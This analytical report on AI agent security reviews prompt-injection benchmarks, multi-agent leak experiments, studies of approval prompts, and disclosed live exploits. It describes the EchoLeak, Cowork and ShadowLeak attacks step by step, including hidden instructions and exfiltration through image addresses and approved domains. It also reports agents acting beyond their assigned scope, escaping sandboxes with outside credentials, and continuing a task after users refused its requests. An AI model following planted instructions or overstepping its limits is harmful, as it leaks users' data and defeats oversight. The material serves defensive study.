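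The transfer results are weaker evidence because participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next, so the attacks were not independent. Attacks that succeeded also sometimes failed when repeated on the same model. The competition tried each attack only once per model, so a recorded success may partly be luck.

### Why the rates are an upper bound, and for what

Dziemian and colleagues call their figures an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability, because participants had advantages that a stranger writing to a mailbox would lack. Participants saw the whole conversation before they wrote the attack. They knew the exact tool call they had to cause, including details such as an email's identifier, and they could see which tools the agent had already used. They could also see how the agent responded and try again before asking for a verdict.

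The organizers had also asked vendors to switch off the filters that normally screen a model's input. Most models ran without their "thinking" mode, in which a model reasons at length before acting. Against Kimi K2, 30% of the selected attacks succeeded with thinking on and 35% with it off, so running models without thinking may have raised the attack success rates somewhat.

A skilled attacker with the same information would still do better than the "upper bound" rates. Those rates are averages over all participants, and a small number of participants produced a large share of the successes.

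The test also leaves out whole types of attack. The attacker controlled one part of one outside source and had one turn, although the agent could make several tool calls within it. He could not:

- send a second email that responded to what the agent did with the first;
- divide an instruction between a message and a shared document;
- store something in the agent's memory and wait a week.

The test therefore mostly doesn't measure whether a compromise lasts or spreads to other people's agents. On the other hand, each scenario began with the agent already reading the poisoned item, while a real attacker must first get it past the spam filter and in front of the agent.

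### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

The calculation for Willison's 1% failure rate works for any probability *p*. With *k* independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^k$$

At the lowest attack success rate in the Arena, 0.5%, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. At the highest rate, 8.5%, ten attempts give a 59% chance.

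Some developers and testers have measured attack success over repeated attempts, so the formula can be checked. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the technology site VentureBeat reports a test of Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without safeguards.

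| Model | Success on one attempt | Attempts allowed | Formula predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |

The formula's predictions are too high every time, and the gap for Opus 4.5 widens as attempts accumulate. This is probably because scenarios differ in difficulty. Suppose that attacks succeed 10% of the time in half of all scenarios and never in the other half. The average success rate is 5%, so the formula predicts a 99% chance of success after 100 attempts. The true figure is 50%, because more attempts don't help in the second half. Difficulty varied similarly in the Arena, where attackers beat Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the rates.

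An attacker who sees why an attempt failed can improve the next one. In the Arena, attackers had a burst of successes against several models, which may have followed the discovery of a good method. An attacker who emails a stranger often gets no such feedback. If he sends the same text to 100 people who use the same assistant, his attempts are not independent, so the text may work on many of them or on hardly any.

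The value of *k* is just as uncertain. Dziemian and colleagues warn that even low rates matter when an agent processes thousands of outside items a day, but *k* includes only the hostile ones. If 3 of 3,000 messages contain an attack, *k* is 3, and at a success rate of 0.5% per attack, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1.5%. That figure also holds only if the three attacks are as good as those that participants wrote with the conversation in front of them. The Arena's rates are therefore better for comparing models than for predicting what will happen to a mailbox.

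Skilled attempts may become easier to make, though. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a 2026 study of automated attackers, language models wrote and revised the attacks. More capable models were better at this, including at rewording an instruction so that the target model would not treat it as suspicious.

### Why an earlier competition reported 100%

Gray Swan had run a larger competition in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios. The paper gives a success rate of 100%. Most of the difference between that figure and the Arena's single-digit rates comes from the two competitions counting results differently.

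| What is counted | 2025 competition | Indirect Prompt Injection Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Successes as a share of attempts | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Target behaviours that attackers brought about at least once, by model | 100% for every model | 35% to 100% |

In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou gives the red-team competition's result as both a 100% success rate and one violation in every 25 chats. Both can be true because the 100% is the share of target behaviours that someone got a model to show at least once, and with 1.8 million attempts, even rare successes count towards it. The 100% shows that none of the models was immune, while the rate per chat gives a rough idea of how much work a violation took.

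The organizers also selected 4,700 of the best attacks and replayed them against 19 models. A single query produced a violation for 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model, and ten queries raised that share to nearly 100% for most models. Much like those in the Arena's transfer set, these attacks had already worked before they were replayed.

The 2025 rules also differed in letting participants talk to the agent directly or plant instructions in its data, aim for forbidden text or forbidden actions, and attack without concealing anything. Planting instructions in data, known as indirect injection, succeeded 27.1% of the time, measured per user session, compared with 5.7% for direct chat. This matters for connected agents because even an owner who trusts everyone who can chat with the agent can't vet everyone who can email it.

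### Scores for current models

The models in the Arena date from 2025, and developers have released several generations since. Some developers publish injection scores in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model and reports the tests its developer ran. In these cards, the same model can look safe in one setting and weak in another.

VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed on all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. In a graphical interface with extended thinking, the same attack succeeded on 17.8% of single attempts, and safeguards reduced the success rate after 200 attempts only from 78.6% to 57.1%. VentureBeat also reports that attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, or 2.09% with safeguards, and on about 31% in a browser before safeguards.

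The next model, Claude Opus 5, did much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on it in 129 browser scenarios. On a Gray Swan test, 2.0% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Schneier on Security quotes higher rates on that test for other companies' models: 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

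Zero successes in 129 scenarios is a good result, but even if the scenarios were a random sample, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could be as high as about 2.3% at the 95% confidence level. The testers chose the scenarios, so that limit may not apply. Schneier on Security similarly says that nobody can prevent prompt injection in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking particular forms.

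Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, states that the model did at least as well as Opus 5 on every injection test it reports. But the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the same set of agent tests. Resisting instructions in an email and refusing a user's own harmful request are different skills, and a developer can improve one while the other gets worse.

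Anthropic sells the model it scored, so outside tests are a useful check, though they rarely use the newest models. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, tested 19 models and judged that 19.6% of attacked runs were compromised on average. A simpler automatic check put the average at 15.4%, so the choice of judge alone changed the result by about four percentage points. The rate was 41.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview and 8.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

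Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate of only 1.3% in the Arena. Both tests used a model called Haiku 4.5, but they differed in their attacks, tasks and definitions of success. If a buyer compares rival models using scores from different tests, the difference may therefore reflect the tests more than the models.

*INFUSE* also measured how attacks affect an agent's ordinary tasks, which attack success rates don't capture. Haiku 4.5 completed 75.0% of these tasks normally and 52.6% under attack, so an attacker who fails to steal anything may still stop the agent from doing its job.

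### Tests with several steps

In *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*, Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested agents on multi-step tasks in AgentDojo's simulated bank, where an agent looks up transactions and makes payments. They combined 16 user tasks with 9 malicious aims and 4 types of attack, which gave 576 tests for each of nine small open models. The attacks hijacked the agent in 82% to 100% of the tests, depending on the model.

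These rates are much higher than the Arena's, but the number of steps probably doesn't explain the gap. The hijacked agents nearly always obeyed the planted text at the first opportunity, so the attack didn't need a long task. The models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, were far smaller than leading commercial ones, and some struggled with their ordinary work. The attack also didn't have to stay hidden from the user.

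Zhu and colleagues tested six simple defences, including warnings in the prompt, keyword filters and a second model acting as judge, and most did little. One common method, which repeats the user's request after the outside text, raised Qwen3-14B's hijack rate by about one percentage point. A detector that read the model's internal activity just before a tool call was more promising, and could often recognize a hijack and stop it. It requires access to the model's internals, which customers of closed commercial models don't have.

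### When one agent passes the instruction to another

In some systems, a central agent, the orchestrator, receives the user's request and assigns parts of it to specialist agents, such as one that searches a database and one that sends email. This appears to keep private data separate from the channels that could send it out. In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) tested whether the separation holds.

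They built an imitation of a company's personnel system. Anyone could query a public table of employees, but only privileged users could query a private one with social security numbers. The attacker had no such privilege, so asking the agent for the numbers was useless. The attack instead ran as follows:

1. The attacker places an instruction in a text field of the public table.
2. A privileged colleague asks an ordinary question, and the database agent reads that field.
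3. The database agent fetches the social security numbers, which this colleague is allowed to see.
4. It returns them to the orchestrator with a request to send them on.
5. The orchestrator tells the email agent to send them to the attacker.

The colleague had asked only which department somebody worked in, and the access control worked as designed throughout. This is a confused deputy problem involving three deputies instead of one.

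Naik and colleagues ran the test 3,000 times on each of five models and reported the average number of user queries per leak. GPT-4.1-mini leaked once every 4 to 9 queries, depending on the size of the database and how much the attacker knew about it. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked once every 9 to 20 queries, and GPT-4.1 once every 17 to 56. The reasoning model o4-mini leaked only with the smallest database, about once in 500 queries, and Claude Sonnet 4 did not leak at all. Hiding the database's structure from the attacker reduced leaks only slightly.

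Even Sonnet 4's clean record depended on the setup, so a firm can't secure a multi-agent system just by making its best model the orchestrator. In a test without the email agent, where the attack asked for the numbers to be copied into the public table, Sonnet 4 sometimes complied. It also failed as the orchestrator when GPT-4.1-mini ran the other agents, with one leak for every 6 to 16 queries. The weaker model had rephrased the instruction before passing it on, and Sonnet 4 no longer detected the attack.

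Naik and colleagues estimate that a rate of 1 in 500 could cause a leak within five days at a company with 100 people. This assumes that each person asks one question a day and that every question leads the agent to the poisoned record. The resulting 500 queries would carry a 63% chance of at least one leak. In a real company, most questions would probably never touch the record. The researchers also assumed that the attacker could write to the public table, though they suggest plausible ways to do this, such as sending a customer complaint that the firm's software files automatically. All five models are now old.

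*OMNI-LEAK* passes an instruction along inside one firm's system, but the instruction doesn't copy itself. Morris II, a laboratory prototype of a worm that Cohen, Bitton and Nassi presented in 2024, copies itself between applications built on language models without any click from the victim. Naik and colleagues mention a later experiment by Lee and Tiwari, also from 2024, in which malicious prompts spread from agent to agent in a system without a central orchestrator. They think something similar could work with an orchestrator but did not test it.

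The Arena's success rates allow a rough estimate of how many agents a worm would have to reach to keep growing. At 8.5%, each compromised agent would have to reach at least 12 new ones, and at 0.5%, more than 200. Many people have 12 contacts, but far fewer have 12 contacts whose agents read incoming mail and send messages without approval. The worm's text would also have to work unchanged in every mailbox, while the Arena's participants could tailor their text to a conversation they had read.

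### Harmful actions that nobody requested

Overreach needs a different kind of test because there is no planted instruction, so testers can't count how often agents follow one. Instead, they give the agent a legitimate task with a clear boundary, make it tempting to cross, and observe whether it does. In a UK AISI simulation from September 2026, agents attacked targets outside their assigned scope although nobody had asked them to. The test was entirely simulated, unlike the institute's separate runs on the live internet.

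OpenAI has published a more reassuring result for GPT-6 Cyber, a model specialized in finding software vulnerabilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that the model left an out-of-scope service alone in 99.93% of tests, and in every test when it was also given safety instructions. OpenAI ran the tests itself and used only one kind of bait, so they can't rule out other forms of overreach.

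Anthropic gave its models more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them. Most of the tasks required a model to get out of the sandbox. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2, released in November, in 3.1%.

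That is a large improvement in three releases, and it suggests that training can reduce overreach. The rates are weak evidence of how often agents overreach in ordinary office work, where they can usually finish a task without breaking a rule. The improvement itself is also in some doubt, because suspicions of being tested appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of earlier Claude models. Anthropic concedes that this makes the model's behaviour outside the laboratory harder to predict.

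## User studies: what people notice and approve

A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. One supplier's note contains planted instructions, and the agent follows them by copying the raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The user approves because the agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary. The auditor now has data that the user had said not to share.

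Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, use the term "cumulative authorization failure" for an action that is permitted by itself but completes a workflow the user forbade. They contrast it with a local violation, which is visible in the request itself, such as a request to send a file to a prohibited address. A cumulative violation becomes visible only when someone connects the request to earlier steps, so even a careful reader can't find it in a prompt that shows only the next step.

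In 2026, several research groups ran studies with people to measure what users miss when their agent is attacked. Threat analyses often assume that users would notice nothing, and the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena used a language model to judge whether the agent's answer gave the attack away.

### Four ways to show the same request

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four approval screens. Each participant decided whether to approve 12 requests, half of them malicious, which gave 960 decisions. The requests came from simulated workflows of up to 12 steps, involving email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing.

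The conventional screen gave a short description of the next action. Another screen added the exact details of the call, such as the file and the recipient. The log screen also showed the user's original restriction and every earlier event in chronological order. The consequence screen contained the same facts as the log but combined the relevant ones into a single statement. In the invoice case, it showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. It did not label this a violation, so the participant still had to compare it with the restriction.

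| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Full log in order of time | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Consequence display | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Unsafe approvals were 22.5 percentage points lower with the log than with the conventional prompt, and another 8.3 points lower when the same facts appeared as a consequence. After adjustment for task type, task length and trial order, that last difference was −7.9 points, with a 95% credible interval from −19.7 to 3.8. The interval includes zero, so the consequence display may not have reduced unsafe approvals compared with the log. When violations depended on a chain of several steps, participants approved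 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each display.

The sample was small and unpaid, and the researchers had not published an analysis plan before collecting the data, so they describe the results as exploratory. Every second request contained an attack, which gave participants more reason for suspicion than they would have on an ordinary working day. Even so, participants using the best screen failed to stop about one unsafe request in four.

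The consequence display also needs software that knows where each file came from. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks this independently of the agent's own account. When the agent reads the inputs *z*₁ to *z*ₖ and writes a new file *z*′, the new file inherits the ancestry of all of them:

$$L(z') \supseteq \bigcup_{i=1}^{k} L(z_i)$$

Under this rule, report.csv keeps its link to the raw invoice rows whatever the agent calls it. A legitimate file of totals also comes from those rows, so the monitor has to check both what the agent read and how it derived the file. In a separate test without participants, the monitor detected 107 of 120 violations. The user study assumed the on-screen statement was correct, so it didn't measure what people do when the monitor misses a violation.

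### Approval laundering

In the invoice case, the missing information concerns the agent's past steps, but it can also concern the effects of the approved action. *Agent Approval Laundering* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses its title for cases in which the approval record correctly identifies the call but omits some of its effects. Hossain and colleagues cite other work that uses the same name for a different failure, in which the system executes a different action from the one the user approved.

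In an example Zhang and colleagues took from Vite, an open-source tool for building websites, a coding agent asked for permission to install the project's packages. The installation started another script that wrote a file in the project folder, but the approval record listed only the start of a process. In another example, the record listed a tool for looking up documentation but omitted that the tool would contact a server on the internet. Both examples were ordinary behaviour, but an attacker who controlled a package or a configuration file could use the same gap to hide a harmful effect behind a familiar command.

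Zhang and colleagues sorted effects into six broad types, including writing files and using the network. An approval covers a call if every possible run *τ* satisfies

$$\mathrm{Eff}(\tau) \subseteq \mathrm{Rep}(p)$$

where Eff(*τ*) is the set of effects that occur and Rep(*p*) is the set that the approval record *p* contains. They compared 111 records with what happened afterwards, and 40 records omitted at least one type of effect. When they added general knowledge of what each command does, 17 records still had a gap, and when they also read the project's configuration files, 13 did.

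These counts don't measure how often real approvals are incomplete, because many of the 111 cases were tests built to produce such effects. In 11 runs on real public projects, the number of incomplete records fell from ten to two to none as the researchers added the same information. The missing effects were therefore usually predictable before the user clicked.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that no decision rule can distinguish a harmless installation from a dangerous one if it uses only their records and the records are identical. A person who sees only those records can't tell them apart either. The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether people would refuse once the missing effects appeared on the screen. Its categories are also coarse, since "uses the network" would describe both a weather lookup and a data leak.

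### Rules written in advance

A user could avoid judging each request under pressure by deciding beforehand what the agent may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions, which included handling mail and arranging a trip to the airport. The simulation had no attacker. The day's tasks required 11 of the actions, and the other seven were overreach, such as reading private messages, buying a lounge pass or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

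Some participants approved or refused each action individually. Others saw only the ten actions that a language model had selected for review, which included all seven cases of overreach. The remaining group first wrote a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| Design | Participants | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Total time on permissions |
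|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 s |
| Selection by a model | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 s |
| Rules written by the user | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 s |

The users' own rules gave the weakest protection. They blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action (95% CI 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the model-selected design, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

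The rules mostly postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and when the agent asked, they usually agreed. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 by hand, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. None of the required actions fell into the private information category, so a "never" rule there would have blocked only overreach, but 23 of 35 participants still chose "ask". Their choice was understandable because they didn't know in advance which actions would be required.

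People in this group approved 66.8% of the overreach requests they saw, compared with 40.3% in the group asked to approve every action. The reason is less clear. Setting rules may have made them feel protected, but Yan's data can't show this, partly because the rules also determined which requests they saw. Participants in all three designs reported a strong sense of control, so that feeling was a poor guide to how well they were protected.

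Some approvals were reasonable. In the group asked to approve each action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had requested but many travellers would welcome. Reading private messages is more worrying. In the same group, 35% allowed it, as did 74% of those in the rule-writing group who saw the request. But the messages were fictional, and people may guard their own more carefully.

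Yan preregistered the main comparisons but not the analysis of how overreach got through. Yan also added participants to the rule-writing group after the initial random assignment, but the result was similar without them.

### Whether people notice a compromised agent

Approval studies show participants a request, but a user may see only the finished result from an agent that an attacker has manipulated. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice such manipulation. They paid 303 people, most of them frequent users of AI tools, to complete tasks with an agent in a realistic workspace. Each participant received three of nine scenarios, and every scenario contained an attack. In one, a malicious email made a mail agent send out private information and delete the evidence. In another, a hidden note in a résumé changed the agent's ranking of job candidates.

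Participants also saw one of three warnings: a disclaimer at the start, a reminder beside every answer, or an alert that interrupted the work when the agent produced suspicious output. After the tasks, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual or questionable, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. By this generous measure, 8.6% noticed with the disclaimer, 20.0% with the reminder and 25.0% with the alert. Only 2.7% correctly described the attack, although about 75% had said beforehand that they were confident they could spot problems with AI.

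This is the most direct evidence that users would miss a compromised agent, and the low rates are credible. The ranking of the warnings is less certain, because Li and colleagues describe three groups of about 100 people each, but their results table gives group sizes of 183, 60 and 60. If the table is right, the difference between the reminder and the alert is three people. The study also had no scenario in which the agent behaved honestly, so it can't show how often the stronger warnings make people suspect an honest agent.

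The alert appeared whenever the attack did. Real products may be less reliable, because they can interrupt the user only if their software has detected something suspicious. Three-quarters of the participants who received the alert still reported nothing unusual.

Li and colleagues also report that, with the disclaimer, technical experts noticed attacks in 6.8% of cases, compared with 9.6% for other participants. According to the table, this is roughly 5 of 69 people against 11 of 114. These numbers are too small to conclude that expertise makes people less alert.

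### Checking work that looks finished

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern among programmers, although their groups were even smaller. The most experienced participants caught 57% of hidden faults in an agent's code, and beginners caught 17%.

The researchers first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. Several had accepted plausible results without much checking and realized it only later, when something went wrong. One said a citation to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it".

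In the laboratory study that followed, 36 participants each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a fault that failed the automatic checks in two, and had a fault that passed them in the other two. Participants were told in the instructions that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code. Among the faults that passed the checks, 71 had a usable result, and participants fixed only 28 of them. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the fault, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

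In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the required checks, for instance by running an example or asking the agent to review its own work. But these extra checks produced evidence that could reveal the fault in only 35 cases, and participants misread it in five of those. In one task, the code was supposed to add up charges and refunds but ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not have shown this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would have.

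A visible fault made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a visible one, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

The faults were coding errors that no attacker had planted, and participants could inspect every line of code. The shopkeeper who reads "Invoice paid, copy saved" has less to inspect. If she checks the result, she will probably check that the invoice was paid, which wouldn't reveal that the agent also sent a copy to a stranger.

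### Approval fatigue

More approval prompts give users more chances to refuse, but they also take time and attention. People who have approved many harmless requests may start to approve without reading, a habit called approval fatigue. Designers disagree about how much this should limit the use of prompts.

Yan's results support frequent prompts. People who had to approve every action blocked the most overreach, and the extra prompts took little time. But they faced 18 decisions, at about eight seconds each, in a single session that was too short to show what happens after months of use.

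Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, studied people who had used agents for longer. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Among those respondents, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that having to approve everything defeats the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

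These are self-reports from a sample recruited through professional contacts and online communities. The true share who approve without reading may well be higher, since few people like to admit it. Salerno and colleagues also cite a 93% approval rate for permission prompts among users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. That rate alone doesn't demonstrate fatigue, because a perfectly attentive user would approve the same share if 93% of requests were harmless and useful.

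Because attacks are rare, people can easily get into the habit of approving everything. In Hossain and colleagues' study, a participant who did so would have been wrong half the time. If one real request in 1,000 is malicious, a user who approves everything is wrong only once in 1,000 decisions, and may never find out if the attack is concealed. Careful reading also takes time. At the study's median times, 40 requests a day would take about 11 minutes with the conventional prompt and 22 with the consequence display.

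In the survey, 76.6% of practitioners said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely, and 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access. This is sensible protection against deletion, but it protects less against silent copying, which needs only read access and a way to send data out. However, 58.9% said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information.

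One interviewee refused several requests from OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which then stopped asking but continued the task. Codex may have found a legitimate alternative, but the interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals.

One compromise is to ask users less often and only about what matters. In Yan's experiment, a model selected which requests to show, cutting the number of prompts from 18 to 10 without leaving out any overreach, but participants still approved 46.1% of the overreach. Having fewer requests to read did not make them noticeably more careful, at least within a few minutes.

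Hossain and colleagues suggest that software should block clear violations and leave uncertain cases to a person, but they did not test that arrangement. In their experiment, the monitor blocked uncertain cases too, without asking anyone. This reduced unauthorized actions from 52 to 6 in 120 runs of one small open model under attack, and from 58 to 7 with another. The blocking prevented little legitimate work when the monitor could see everything the agent did. When the monitor had an incomplete record of the agent's activity, blocking every uncertain case reduced the share of harmless tasks completed to 76.7%. An agent connected to services from several companies could easily produce such a record. Leaving uncertain cases to a person would then mean more prompts, so their suggestion depends on better logging than many users have today.

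### People who never look

Participants in approval studies have agreed to review requests and have little else to do for 20 minutes, whereas many real users set their agent to act without asking, or start a task and leave. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 40.2% said they let agents run with little active monitoring. Eight of the 115 respondents had never noticed an agent asking for permission. The survey ended there for them, so its figures on how people read prompts exclude them.

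If someone reviews a share *r* of harmful actions and approves a share *a* of those, and nothing else stops the rest, the share that goes ahead is

$$(1-r) + ra$$

Suppose that users review half of all harmful actions as carefully as Hossain and colleagues' participants did, and that the rest go ahead unreviewed. Then 77.5% of harmful actions would go ahead with the conventional prompt and 62.1% with the consequence display, a gap of about 15 percentage points, compared with about 31 in the study. If users review only a tenth, the gap shrinks to about 3 points. The share that users review, *r*, is unknown for mail, calendar and payment agents, and a study that requires every participant to review can't measure it.

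Li and colleagues' study comes closer to ordinary use, because participants were trying to finish a task rather than inspect an agent. But they worked beside the agent throughout, and the researchers asked them straight afterwards whether they had noticed anything unusual. Someone whose agent answers mail overnight may not be asked. However, that person knows their own suppliers, has their own money at stake and may see a strange entry on a bank statement weeks later. None of these experiments followed people long enough to measure how often that happens.

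## Attacks that researchers carried out on live products

Laboratory tests often leave out parts of a commercial product. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, for example, the filters that normally screen a model's input were off. Researchers who attack the product itself have to get past those filters, the permission settings and any limits on where data may go. They use accounts they control, so a successful attack takes only data they put there.

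After attacking a live product, a researcher normally follows coordinated disclosure, which means reporting the flaw to the vendor privately and giving it time to reproduce and fix the problem before publishing. OpenAI and the search company Perplexity receive such reports through Bugcrowd, a firm that checks them first. A deadline, often 90 days, keeps a vendor from postponing the fix indefinitely. Some vendors reply that the product works as intended, and the researcher may then publish an attack that still works.

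The vendor's reply matters as evidence because few others can check the researchers' claim. These products run largely on the vendor's servers, so once the vendor changes a product, outsiders can't repeat the attack on the old version.

### EchoLeak and the approved address

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that they could steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an employee an email. Copilot can search the employee's mail, files and chats. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how the attack worked.

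The email addressed its instructions to the human reader and never mentioned an AI, and Microsoft's detector for planted instructions did not block it. Copilot searches for relevant material only when the employee asks a question, so Aim wrote a long email covering many office topics to make Copilot more likely to retrieve it. The instructions told Copilot to put the most sensitive information in its context into the address of an image in its answer. When the employee's browser tried to load the image, the request carried the data out.

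The attack also got past two more controls that should have kept the data from leaving. Microsoft's filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed one way of writing them. The browser could load images only from approved domains, but an approved Microsoft Teams service would fetch any outside address on request, so it passed the data to the attacker's server.

In Aim's first version of the attack, the employee had to click a link, and in another she had to accept an invitation to a website. The later Teams version required neither. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a university case study that relies heavily on Aim's account, the employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image. The email also included an instruction to Copilot not to mention the email as a source.

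Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports that the attack worked with default settings, and Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have stopped it. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June. The public vulnerability record, copied in Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), gives a severity of 9.3 out of 10, marks the report as confirmed and lists exploitation as "none". The severity score reflects how easy and how damaging an attack would be and does not measure the number of victims. The exploitation entry dates from the day of the advisory, and its reliability depends on how well Microsoft searched for earlier attacks. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected.

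Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" attack of its kind, meaning that it worked on a product in commercial use. Even in that sense, "first" is debatable. Willison's comment *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025), which shares its title with Ravia's post, describes EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for working with files on the user's computer (a different product from Microsoft's Copilot Cowork), also leaked files through an approved address. In January 2026 the security firm PromptArmor gave it a document with hidden instructions and asked it to analyse a folder. The agent uploaded files from the folder to the attacker's Anthropic account without showing an approval prompt. Cowork blocked most outside addresses, but it allowed Anthropic's upload service, and the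 document contained the attacker's credentials for that service. The attack required more from the user than EchoLeak did, because the user had to connect the folder and add the poisoned document. The researcher Johann Rehberger had reported the underlying weakness to Anthropic in October 2025, before Cowork existed, and it had still not been fixed when PromptArmor published its findings.

A list of approved addresses therefore doesn't stop an attacker from receiving data if a service on the list forwards requests or accepts uploads into any customer's account.

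### ShadowLeak, step by step

In EchoLeak, the data left through the employee's browser, where her company had some chance of seeing it. The security company Radware removed that chance in its 2025 attack, ShadowLeak. It targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that spends 5 to 30 minutes gathering material for a report. Radware's *ShadowLeak* assumes that the user has connected Gmail and turned on web search. Those two settings are enough to complete Willison's lethal trifecta, even without permission to send mail.

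The attack ran as follows:

1. The attacker sends an email that looks like ordinary business about a company restructuring. It contains instructions for an AI assistant, which the attacker can hide from the reader with tiny or white text.
2. The mailbox also holds a genuine message from the personnel department with an employee's name and home address. In the test, the researchers had put it there.
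3. The user asks Deep Research to go through the day's emails and collect everything about a new employee.
4. The agent reads both messages. The planted text tells it to look up the employee in what it describes as a company directory.
5. The agent takes the name and address from the genuine message, encodes them and adds them to the web address of the supposed directory, which belongs to the attacker.
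6. The agent's browsing tool opens that address from OpenAI's servers, and the attacker's server records the request with the data in it.
7. The user receives her report. Nothing on her screen shows that the agent opened the address.

The user's company can't intercept step 6 because the request never touches her computer or the company's network. Radware also found no restriction on the addresses the agent could open, whereas ChatGPT let a user's browser load images only from trusted domains. The company could still remove invisible text from incoming mail before the agent reads it, which Radware recommends but considers much less effective than checking whether the agent's actions still match the user's request. Once mail has reached the agent, OpenAI is best placed to see a leak, and finding nothing in her own logs gives a customer little evidence that no leak occurred.

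OpenAI received the report on 18 June 2025 and fixed the flaw in early August without telling Radware. It marked the report as resolved on 3 September.

### What a 100% success rate measures

Radware reports that the final version succeeded every time in repeated tests. It doesn't give the number of tests, which matters a great deal. If all *n* independent attempts succeed, the results are still compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate as low as

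$$p_{\min} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

This is 74% after 10 attempts and 94% after 50. Either would be alarming, but neither would show that the attack never fails.

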